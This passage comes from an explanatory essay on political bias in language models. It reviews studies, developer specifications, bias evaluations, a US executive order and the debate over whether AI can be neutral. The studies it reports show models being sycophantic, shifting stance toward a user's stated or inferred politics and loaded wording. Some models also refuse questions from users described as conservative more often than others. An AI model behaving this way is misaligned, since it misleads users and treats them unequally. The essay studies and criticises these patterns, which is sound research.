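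This method measures something companies and voters care about, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate. Hall told Harrison that an answer users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that a correct answer may not seem neutral to them. For example, if a model says the tax bill does not raise taxes on the middle class, an opponent of the bill may well see a slant, even though the answer is right on the bill's own figures. The death penalty is a much better subject for this test because people can agree on the basic facts and still disagree about which values matter most.

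### Who does the model think is asking?

Hall objects to testing models with political quizzes because few people use a chatbot that way. A more serious problem is that the quiz may affect the answers. Models are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, and someone who recites survey questions gives a model clues about who they are.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first confirmed the usual result that all six leaned left, using three different instruments. They then took the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans and added a sentence in which the asker stated an identity, leaving the questions and answer options unchanged.

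| Who the asker claims to be | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' than Republicans' |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| An academic auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure with no identity |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. On this measure, all six moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

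The progressive identity had much less effect. Törnberg and Schimmel calculated how far the models' answers moved towards or away from each party's voters, and found that the conservative identity moved them eight times as far as the progressive one. The difference in the table is smaller (28 to 62 percentage points for the conservative identity and 10 to 17 for the progressive one), partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions can't side with them much more often.

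Their explanation is that the models already assume the asker leans left. When they asked the models to describe the person behind an unmarked questionnaire, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. In another test, the models had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving their own. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no identity given, 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat and 19% when the asker was a conservative Republican.

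These reports are suggestive, but Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasoning may not describe what produced the answer. They also note that the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), which they take as a sign of accommodation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only six models, and if all six had ended up in roughly the same place, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest whatever the cause.

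The left lean is still real, since a user who gives no identity gets the left-leaning answer, at least in this format. But the experiment undermines the idea that one questionnaire score describes how a model will treat everyone.

### Swapping one term for another

Most people don't state their party before asking a question, but their wording may reveal it. The broadest test of whether this changes a model's answer is POLI-SHIFT, which Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran on ten models in *Framing the Narrative*. It covers ten topics, including immigration, abortion and climate policy, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven of the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and three are closed: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

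For each topic, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". Models answered both on a five-point scale and, separately, in up to 50 words of free text, which three of the ten models then scored for stance. The framing effect is the average stance under one side's wording minus the average under the other's:

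framing effect = mean stance (pro-side wording) − mean stance (anti-side wording)

"Pro-side" is the researchers' label for one side of each issue, usually the more liberal one. A positive effect means the model's answer moved towards the side whose language the user used.

Changing the terms moved stance by an average of 0.74 points across all ten models and both answer formats. A second treatment, which gave the models slanted premises instead of slanted terms, moved it by 1.14 points. These are the averages by type of model:

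| | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Change of terms, multiple choice | 1.10 points | 0.51 points |
| Change of terms, free text | 0.66 points | 0.31 points |
| Slanted premises, multiple choice | 0.76 points | 0.66 points |
| Slanted premises, free text | 1.68 points | 1.22 points |
| Pairs where the terms reversed the side taken, multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Pairs where the terms reversed the side taken, free text | 9.8% | 1.2% |

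Averaged over the two formats, open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs when the terms changed, and closed models did so in 4.2%. GPT-6 Luna accounts for most of the closed models' switches. It switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while the other two closed models each did so in at most 0.9%.

The effect also varied a lot by topic. It was largest for the war in Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and smallest for immigration (0.28). Anyone who judges the problem by the familiar argument over "illegal" and "undocumented" will therefore underestimate it on most other topics.

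The terms in a pair are not always synonyms. In one example, "Russia's unprovoked invasion" became "Russia's special military operation", and "the Ukrainian government" became "the Kiev regime". "Unprovoked" makes a claim about how the war began, and "regime" suggests that the government lacks legitimacy. Someone who accepted these descriptions could reasonably be more willing to send weapons after reading the first version than the second. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept this and say that they measured sensitivity to loaded wording, not to swaps between exact synonyms.

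That caveat is a better excuse for small shifts than for reversals. A well-informed model knows that both versions refer to the same war and the same government, so the change in wording gives it no new information about whether Britain should send help. A person would have that excuse for changing sides only if they hadn't realised the two questions were about the same thing.

The free-text reversal rate is uncertain because it depends on which model judges the answers. For the open-weight models, it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%. The average shifts varied much less and were positive with every judge. Three members of the research team scored 200 of the open-weight models' answers, and their consensus correlated with the judges' at 0.85.

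Four models, including all three closed ones, ran with reasoning switched off, so these results don't show how they would perform with it on. Reasoning might help a model detect loaded terms, but it might also help the model infer what the user wants to hear.

### Loaded questions

The strongest effects came from questions that took one side's argument for granted. One such question asks how immigration "depress[es] wages and take[s] jobs from American workers", rather than whether it affects wages. The opposing version asks how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits. In free text, the difference in stance between answers to the two sides' questions ranged from 0.70 points for GPT-6 Luna to 2.21 for Mistral Large.

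A model that answers a question by explaining how immigration could lower wages hasn't necessarily adopted the user's politics. It should also tell the user if the premise is disputed or wrong, which is hard to do properly in 50 words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that the score doesn't distinguish a model that endorses the premise from one that only engages with it.

The question "How much will the average family gain from the $3,450 tax cut?" contains such a premise, and a useful reply would correct it before calculating anything.

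The score from the multiple-choice version is even harder to interpret. Models rated one-sided statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reversed the scale for anti-side statements, so that rejecting one counted the same as accepting a pro-side statement. Open-weight models averaged 4.29 on pro-side statements and 2.47 on anti-side ones. Reversing the scale turns 2.47 into 3.53 (6 − 2.47), so the effect is 4.29 − 3.53, or 0.76.

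On this measure, a model that strongly agreed with every pro-side statement and strongly disagreed with every anti-side one would have an effect of zero, because its stance never changed. A model that strongly agreed with everything would have an effect of 4. The score therefore rises when a model tends to agree with any statement it is given. The open-weight models tended to agree with both sides on about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country, and these cases produced 38% of their effect. Such cases produced 16% of the effect for the closed models.

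The raw averages of 4.29 and 2.47 look more like an ordinary lean, since the models mostly accepted one side's statements and rejected the other's. But the two sides' statements were different, and some may have had better evidence behind them. An accurate model would agree more with better-supported claims, whichever side made them, so somebody would have to check the evidence for the statements before calling the gap a bias.

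### When the model knows the user's politics

POLI-SHIFT's third treatment added a short biography of the user before neutrally worded questions. In the eight models with enough usable answers, describing the user as liberal rather than conservative moved the model's stance by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

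Some models also declined to answer conservatives more often. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of questions from users described as conservative, 16.2% from those described as liberal and 11.9% from those described as neutral. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 13.5% for conservatives and 3.1% for liberals. A stance score excludes refusals, so it would not reflect this difference.

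The eightfold asymmetry that Törnberg and Schimmel found did not reappear. Compared with their answers to a user described as ideologically neutral, six of the eight models shifted further for a liberal than for a conservative. Both results could arise if models treat an unidentified user as left-leaning. Describing the user as neutral may then already move their answers towards the centre, leaving more room to shift left for a liberal. But the studies also used different models and questions, so it is too early to say that models accommodate conservatives more than liberals.

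Real users seldom begin with a biography, but some chatbots remember earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested the effect of memory in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent each election question through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 people in five states, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies scored the answers' slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being shown which answers had used memory.

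Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. This is far smaller than the effect of an explicit biography, although the effects were measured on different scales and many users may have told ChatGPT little about their politics. The slant came mainly from what answers emphasised. Only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote gave outright voting advice.

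The change for one person can be larger than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with it on, and the −3 answer recommended the Democratic candidate. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls its results preliminary, but they are still the best indication of what people get from a chatbot they actually use.

### Asking in another language

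The language of a question can matter more than the choice of model. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, they measured where the model's idea of neutral lay between its own versions of the two sides:

1. The model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten that were meant to be neutral.
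2. Software converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. A simple classifier learned to separate the passages for and against.
4. The classifier placed the neutral passages on a scale from −1 to +1, and their average gave the model's "neutral point".

This avoids imposing an American idea of the political centre on a question asked in Greek or Arabic. It also means the score measures only whether a neutral point moves, not whether it is in the right place.

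The models' answers changed with the language. Language accounted for 62% of the variation that the researchers could attribute to language, topic or model, and the model accounted for 12%. No language consistently shifted the answers to one side, because the direction depended on the topic. The 11 models shifted in similar ways, so a user who switched to another company's model would probably get much the same pattern.

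These percentages describe a small part of the total variation. About 88% of the total was between passages written by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic, and it came mostly from differences between the prompts. Language therefore explains about 7.5% of the total and the model about 1.4%. The prompts differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic they asked about, as well as in wording, so their large effect isn't surprising. But testing a model with only one prompt reveals very little about its politics.

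Amayuelas and colleagues can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of a particular translation, because a model translated the short phrases that made up their prompts, and did so only once. Their scores for individual passages agreed only modestly with human raters (correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between raters), though averages by topic agreed better.

A separate test measured even-handedness, meaning whether a model gives matching requests from opposing sides equal care and quality. A model grader found unequal treatment in 14.5% of 12,318 pairs of requests to argue for and against a position. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics, and all 11 models favoured the same side on them. Other graders were more lenient, and one rated 97.2% of pairs even-handed, but they found the same problem topics. This result matters most to users who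 want partisan leaflets, because one side may get better leaflets than the other.

### Models with different leans can agree about slant

A model with a political lean might still recognise slant in someone else's text. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score American news transcripts from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). They then trained a smaller model on those scores and used it to rate more than 400,000 episodes from six stations.

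On 250 excerpts, GPT-4o agreed with three trained research assistants about as well as they agreed with one another. The average kappa, counting near misses as partial agreement, was 0.87 between the model and a person and 0.88 between two people. Agreement was far higher than between fact-checkers on their rating scales, probably because it is easier to tell which side a presenter is on than to decide how misleading a statement is.

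Fox News reinforced Republican views in 69.8% of its segments and expressed negative sentiment towards Democratic ones in 61.6%. MSNBC criticised Republican views in 52.5% of its segments and reinforced Democratic ones in 39.3%. Dutta and colleagues then repeated the analysis on part of the data with models from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models' scores differed in scale and political orientation, but all four reproduced the main findings on the channels' rhetorical strategies.

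This is good evidence that a model's political lean doesn't have to invalidate a comparison. If a model scored every segment five points too liberal, Fox would still score to the right of MSNBC, and a station's mixture of praise and attack might not change.

Claims about how far each station is from the centre are less reliable. From 2017 to 2020, Fox's median score averaged 74.9 and MSNBC's 34.3, which puts Fox 24.9 points from the midpoint of 50 and MSNBC 15.7. If the true centre were at 54.6 on GPT-4o's scale, the two stations would be equally far from it. Fox was also more partisan in the other models' ratings, which makes an error specific to GPT-4o less likely but doesn't rule out one that all the models share.

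The five models may well share a political lean. Dutta and colleagues chose Grok partly because earlier work had found it conservative, but users in the Westwood study saw xAI's models as left-leaning, and a later Grok leaned left in the Post's test. So the models may differ mainly in how far left they lean. The researchers acknowledge that the research assistants who checked the scores might also have a liberal bias.

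Results on written news are less encouraging. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral articles as left-leaning. A left-leaning model might be expected to make the opposite mistake, since neutral articles are to the right of its own position. The models also correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. A model's opinions evidently don't predict which way it will err when it judges other people's writing.

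### From opinions to verdicts

The experiments on stated identity and changes of terms mostly concern opinions, such as whether Britain should arm Ukraine. The language study covers text that models write on request, and the midterm study covers the slant of their answers. Only the two news studies had models judge existing political text, and they asked about its slant rather than whether it would mislead anyone. POLI-SHIFT's one-sided statements come closest to a fact-check because some are factual claims, but each side had different ones.

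The same habits plausibly affect verdicts. A model choosing between Half True and Mostly False has to judge how much an omission matters, and a political lean or a tendency to agree with the user could easily change that judgment. The model also has to infer what readers will conclude, and it might interpret a slogan less charitably when it comes from the side it leans against. These habits are much less likely to affect whether it finds that a $50,000 household pays more tax. A model that changes its opinion of the bill to suit the user may still do that subtraction correctly for everyone.

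Researchers could test this with mirrored claims. Suppose a rival party proposed a bill that raised each household's tax by exactly as much as the hypothetical bill cuts it. "The average household saves $3,450" and "The average household pays $3,450 more" would then be equally accurate and equally misleading about the typical household. A model should give both claims the same verdict, whether the user supports or opposes the original bill and whether they call it "tax relief" or "a tax cut for the rich".

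## What do developers and governments require of models on contested descriptions?

AI developers publish rules for how their models should handle politics, and the US government has set conditions for the models it buys. The main rules call for accuracy on questions of fact and balance where people disagree about values. This is sensible, but it assumes that a model can already tell the two apart. The developers' tests mostly check for balance.

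### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 prohibits the model from ever steering users towards an agenda of its own (OpenAI, 2025). Steering includes "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", concealing relevant facts and refusing to discuss controversial subjects.

The same version makes an objective point of view the model's default. The model should rely on the best evidence for factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance. It should avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless quoting someone or citing a source. Where there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

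On disputed topics, the model should give each position attention in proportion to how widely accepted and how well supported it is. These criteria can conflict. If most voters believed that a typical household would save $3,450 under the hypothetical tax bill, the model would have reason to discuss the belief because it is popular, but also to correct it using the bill's figures.

OpenAI's sample answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" shows how hard balance is to achieve, even in a short text meant as an example of balance. The answer has one paragraph on benefits and one on drawbacks, but it uses "can" for the benefits and "may" or "could" for the drawbacks. An opponent of higher taxes might call this wording slanted, while a supporter might call it accurate because higher rates are more certain to raise revenue than to drive rich people abroad.

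The Spec's honesty principle comes closest to a rule against half-truths. By default, the model should not mislead users or third parties, including by deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A model that knew the distribution of savings but told a user earning $50,000 only that the average household saves $3,450 would break this rule. OpenAI lets explicit instructions from a user or developer override it.

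### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares the two versions and reports that the new one drops the heading "Seek the truth together", which had covered objectivity.

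OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps objectivity as the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Someone who writes "a tax cut for the rich" has probably revealed an opinion, but has not asked for a one-sided answer. POLI-SHIFT found models changing their stance when a user swaps one loaded term for another, which this rule is meant to prevent. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

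An earlier update, on 18 August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This guidance applies to questions such as "How much will the average family gain from the $3,450 tax cut?"

The new value of care could also protect people who read a model's work without talking to it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should consider those who use or rely on its output, and follow the social and professional norms of the setting. It is unclear how much this would help readers of a campaign leaflet, since campaign norms allow a lot of spin.

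Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions of the spec line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. For contested labels, an example would be more useful if the facts were clear but people still disagreed about the phrase.

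### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to be even-handed. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists ideal behaviours, including being factually accurate, giving balanced information and not offering unsolicited political opinions. Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, and should use neutral rather than politically loaded terminology "where possible".

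Anthropic repeated the preference for neutral terms in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The constitution is stricter about Claude's own statements, which should not create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. This rule covers the claim about the average household almost exactly, but it applies only to what Claude sincerely asserts, not to a persuasive essay that a user has requested.

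Neutral terms remove only some of the slant, because Claude would still have to choose which figures to give. It could avoid that choice by writing just "the tax bill", but then readers wouldn't learn who gains.

Other developers have published less detailed rules. xAI has released some of the system prompts for its model Grok, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In a 2025 version, xAI told Grok to seek sources representing all sides and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Google's guidance for its Gemini app favours giving a range of views on contested political subjects unless the user asks for a single view. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

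### Two requests about the tax bill

Suppose a user asks whether "a tax cut for the rich" is a misleading description of the bill. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules suggest much the same answer. The model should report that the top tenth of households gets 87% of the savings and that each household outside that group saves $500. It should add that the phrase is wrong if it means only the rich gain, and that otherwise people disagree about what makes a tax cut "for" someone. It can repeat the phrase because it is quoting the user.

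However, the published rules don't specify how the model should reach that result. A model could arguably follow them by treating the whole question as a matter of opinion and giving two paragraphs of arguments without mentioning the $500, or by treating it as purely factual and ruling the phrase true or false.

Suppose a user wants a campaign leaflet attacking the bill as "a tax cut for the rich". In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience, such as a speech in favour of an election candidate. It forbids content designed to manipulate the views of a specific person or demographic group, so the model should refuse to adapt the leaflet to play on the fears of, say, retired men in one town. In the same passage, OpenAI warns that its usage policies prohibit political campaigning, so the model may be allowed to write a leaflet that a campaign is not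 allowed to use.

Anthropic's position on the leaflet is also mixed. Anthropic says Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints on request. But it also lists character traits it has used in training since early 2024, and under one of them Claude refuses to write rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda". Anthropic calls this training experimental and says it regularly revises the traits. A model trained on both could reasonably write the leaflet or decline.

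| | Is the phrase misleading? | Write a leaflet using the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Give the facts and the main views, without taking a side unless asked | Write it for a broad audience, but don't target a particular group |
| Anthropic | Give the facts and the main views, in neutral terms | Give the best case for the view, but avoid producing political advertising |

If the user also wanted to include a misleading figure, the honesty rules would do little to protect the leaflet's readers. An explicit instruction can override OpenAI's default against misleading third parties, and Anthropic's rule doesn't cover persuasive writing. Other rules against harm or misuse might still apply. For example, OpenAI notes that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies, but that restricts the user rather than the model.

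### How OpenAI measures bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from a liberal question in emotionally charged language, through a neutral one, to a charged conservative one. On border policy, for instance, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one says the country is being invaded. A model grader, GPT-5 thinking, then scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), looking for five kinds of bias:

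1. **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond factual disagreement, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
2. **User escalation:** mirroring and amplifying the stance in the question.
3. **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
4. **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one.
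5. **Political refusals:** declining to answer without a valid reason.

These criteria leave a model few acceptable responses when a user complains about "this tax cut for the rich". It may be escalating if it repeats the phrase as its own description, or invalidating the user if it puts the phrase in scare quotes. It can avoid both by attributing the phrase to the bill's opponents and giving the figures.

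OpenAI's two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier models. The earlier scores were already low, at worst 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reduction was only about 0.03 or 0.04. OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero either, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining bias was avoidable. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* suggests that the models picked up this pattern from their training data or from the people who rated their answers.

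OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. It acknowledges that this figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in a thousand answered such a question, a rate just under 0.01% of all responses could still mean that nearly 10% of those answers were biased.

The test also excludes answers that use web search. These answers matter most for questions about a new bill, because a model without search may not know what the bill says.

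### How Anthropic measures even-handedness

Anthropic tests a model's even-handedness by giving it two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for a Republican one. The 1,350 pairs of prompts covered 150 topics and included requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

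| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic regards the differences among the top four as very small. It also found that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, and Claude's system prompt told it to follow the same list of ideal behaviours. GPT-5 had no such instructions, so its lower score is weak evidence that it is less even-handed. All of these models are now old, and the table is more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a model.

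Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% and acknowledged opposing views in 35%. More acknowledgement isn't always better. A paragraph on the opposing evidence may help a student who asks what research supports a policy, but a campaigner who asked for a leaflet would delete it.

The test covered mainly American politics and looked at single answers, not longer conversations. Companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow the even-handedness rules, as long as they comply with Anthropic's usage policy.

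### When two graders disagree

When a model grades other models, the verdict may depend on which model does the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude Opus 4.1's in 94% of cases and GPT-5's in 92%. Anthropic points out that human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

The agreement is less impressive after allowing for chance. The six models' scores average about 90%. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 92% would then give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.56, and the human graders' 85% would give about 0.17. These figures are rough, because the graders' shared samples may have contained more or fewer fair pairs. Consistency also doesn't make the models better judges than people, since two models can share a mistaken idea of fairness.

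An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares how GPT-5 and Claude graded answers to a sample of 250 prompts. They differed most in their scores for Llama 4. Staff who read the answers found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user asked, for example by saying only that the issue is complex and that people have different perspectives. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both sides got real help but one got better arguments and evidence. Claude failed such pairs.

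Part of the gap may be technical. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to possible verdicts, while GPT-5 wrote its verdict directly, so Anthropic could not set exactly the same threshold for both. But the examples also suggest two different ideas of even-handedness. Suppose one user asks for the case against the tax bill and gets a strong argument built on the 87% figure, while another asks for the case in favour and is told that tax policy is complicated. A grader looking for partisan statements might pass the pair, since the second answer contains none, but the two users were plainly treated unequally. Claude's reading seems closer to what most people mean by even-handed, though it is also the reading of Anthropic, which wrote the test.

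### Why a fair score is compatible with a misleading answer

Neither grader's criteria cover whether a reader would come away with a false belief. Suppose a model writes one leaflet saying that the average household saves $3,450, and an opposing one saying that the top tenth gets $300,000 and ordinary families get "the scraps". The first misleads people about the typical saving, and the second may leave them expecting almost nothing. If the two are equally detailed and persuasive, the model has treated both sides alike and deserves a high score for even-handedness, even though it has misled both sets of readers.

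The opposite problem arises when the evidence favours one side. Suppose one user asks for evidence that the bill raises taxes on the middle class, and another asks for evidence that it cuts them. If the evidence favours a cut, an honest model will have much more to offer the second user. A grader that expects both answers to have evidence of similar depth and strength could mark the model down. Anthropic asks Claude for factual accuracy, and OpenAI limits its criterion on coverage to subjects with several legitimate viewpoints. These safeguards are sensible, but somebody still has to decide when a viewpoint is legitimate, and that is much of the difficulty with contested descriptions.

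Equal treatment is a good test for purely moral questions. It is much less suitable for political claims that mix figures with judgments, as most of the claims about the tax bill do. To test those claims, researchers would also need to survey readers.

Both companies justify their approach by appealing to users' independence. OpenAI writes that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It admits that this may be controversial, because the model may stay neutral about things that some people consider morally wrong. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect the user's independence if it makes a more persuasive case for one side. The public may well share these aims. In an OpenAI comparison, people's preferences among answers agreed about 80% of the time with a ranking that GPT-5 Thinking had made from the Spec,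 and agreement was particularly high on objectivity.

These are good reasons for a model not to push its own opinions, but weaker reasons to leave a misleading figure uncorrected, because someone who has the wrong number is not well placed to form an independent opinion about the bill. Balance has a practical advantage for a company that wants customers from every party, since the company can promise equal treatment without judging either side's slogans. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to define or measure political bias.

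### The US government's neutrality rule

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

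The order covers federal purchases, so it doesn't directly regulate what a company offers the public. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Under the guidance, agencies were to ask sellers for documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance relies largely on disclosure, which the order had encouraged by letting companies comply by publishing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A later president could revoke the executive order without Congress because it isn't a statute.

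Under these principles, a model in a government office should give an employee the bill's figures and not describe the bill as "a tax cut for the rich" in its own voice. It could still use the phrase in a text the employee asked for, because the employee would have prompted the judgment. The order does not explain how to tell a partisan judgment from an accurate but unwelcome description.

Supporters argue that taxpayers should not pay for models that distort facts to suit an ideology, and that a government, like any customer, can set conditions for its suppliers. Their best-known example is from 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of America's founders and other historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Google had tried to make Gemini's images of people more diverse, and these images were inaccurate whatever one thinks of that aim.

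Critics object that the order claims to require neutrality but names one side's ideas as dogma. They also worry that companies seeking federal contracts will make their models avoid anything the administration might dislike, including the models they sell to other customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that pressure to abandon work on reducing bias could make models less accurate.

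The objection that the order is one-sided is hard to answer, because the order singles out DEI and gives no example of a conservative dogma. A future administration could keep the same wording and replace "DEI" with a cause that conservatives support. The truth-seeking principle is easier to defend and would be enough to deal with the images of the founders. The rule against intentional bias may also miss much of the political slant that researchers measure, since a model can absorb it from training data without anyone intending it.

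## Is a neutral standard possible, and can approval from both sides supply one?

Companies and the US government both want politically neutral models, but some researchers think that nobody can build one. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that a model can't achieve it, for these reasons:

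1. Nobody can address a political topic without taking some position. Even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point. Moderate views lie between left and right, but they are political views too.
3. Silence isn't neutral, because doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can verify neutrality. If it means neutral consequences, the consequences are uncertain, and if it means neutral intentions, outsiders can't observe them.
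5. Models learn from data and ratings that people produce, and they absorb those people's biases. Their answers also vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a biased answer.

Better training could reduce the biases that models learn, but the points about positions, the spectrum and silence would apply equally to a human civil servant.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer (the output), some to a model's behaviour across many answers (the system), and one to all the models people can use (the ecosystem).

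| Level | Approximation | What it could mean for a question about the tax bill |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer |
| Output | Avoidance | It gives related information, such as the date of the vote |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views |
| Output | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives supporters and opponents the same answer |
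| System | Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own bias |
| System | System transparency | Its developer publishes the model's known biases |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leans |

These approximations conflict. A model that calls the bill "tax relief" for supporters and "a tax cut for the rich" for opponents has reflective neutrality, but most researchers would call it sycophantic. Even avoidance can be slanted. Fisher and colleagues point out that if a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

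### Does the argument cover misleading claims?

The argument is about viewpoints, and it is much less persuasive for a claim like "The average household saves $3,450". A test for misleading claims does rest on the position that people should not come away with false beliefs, but both supporters and opponents of the bill can accept that. The lack of a neutral midpoint doesn't matter either, because nobody needs a moderate position between a typical saving of $500 and one of $3,450.

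The point about silence is a reason to have such a test, since a model that declines to correct the claim helps whoever made it. Researchers can verify the result by surveying readers and checking their answers against the bill, without knowing anyone's intentions.

Fisher and colleagues seem to accept part of this. In their sample procedure for choosing an approximation, questions about uncontested facts, such as where to vote, go straight to "No Approximation Required". The procedure treats questions about "contested or debated facts" separately, and they acknowledge that it has trouble with whether human activity causes climate change. This is a serious weakness in a standard for political claims, because a party could move a fact out of the uncontested category just by disputing it often enough.

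The argument does apply to judgments of importance. People's values affect whether they think a description of the bill must mention the 87% going to the top tenth or the $500 going to each of the other households, so a model that applies one rule to both parties still has to decide which omissions matter. The argument doesn't rule out a neutral finding that a belief is false, but if it is right, choosing which beliefs to check without relying on values seems impossible.

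### Approval from people who disagree

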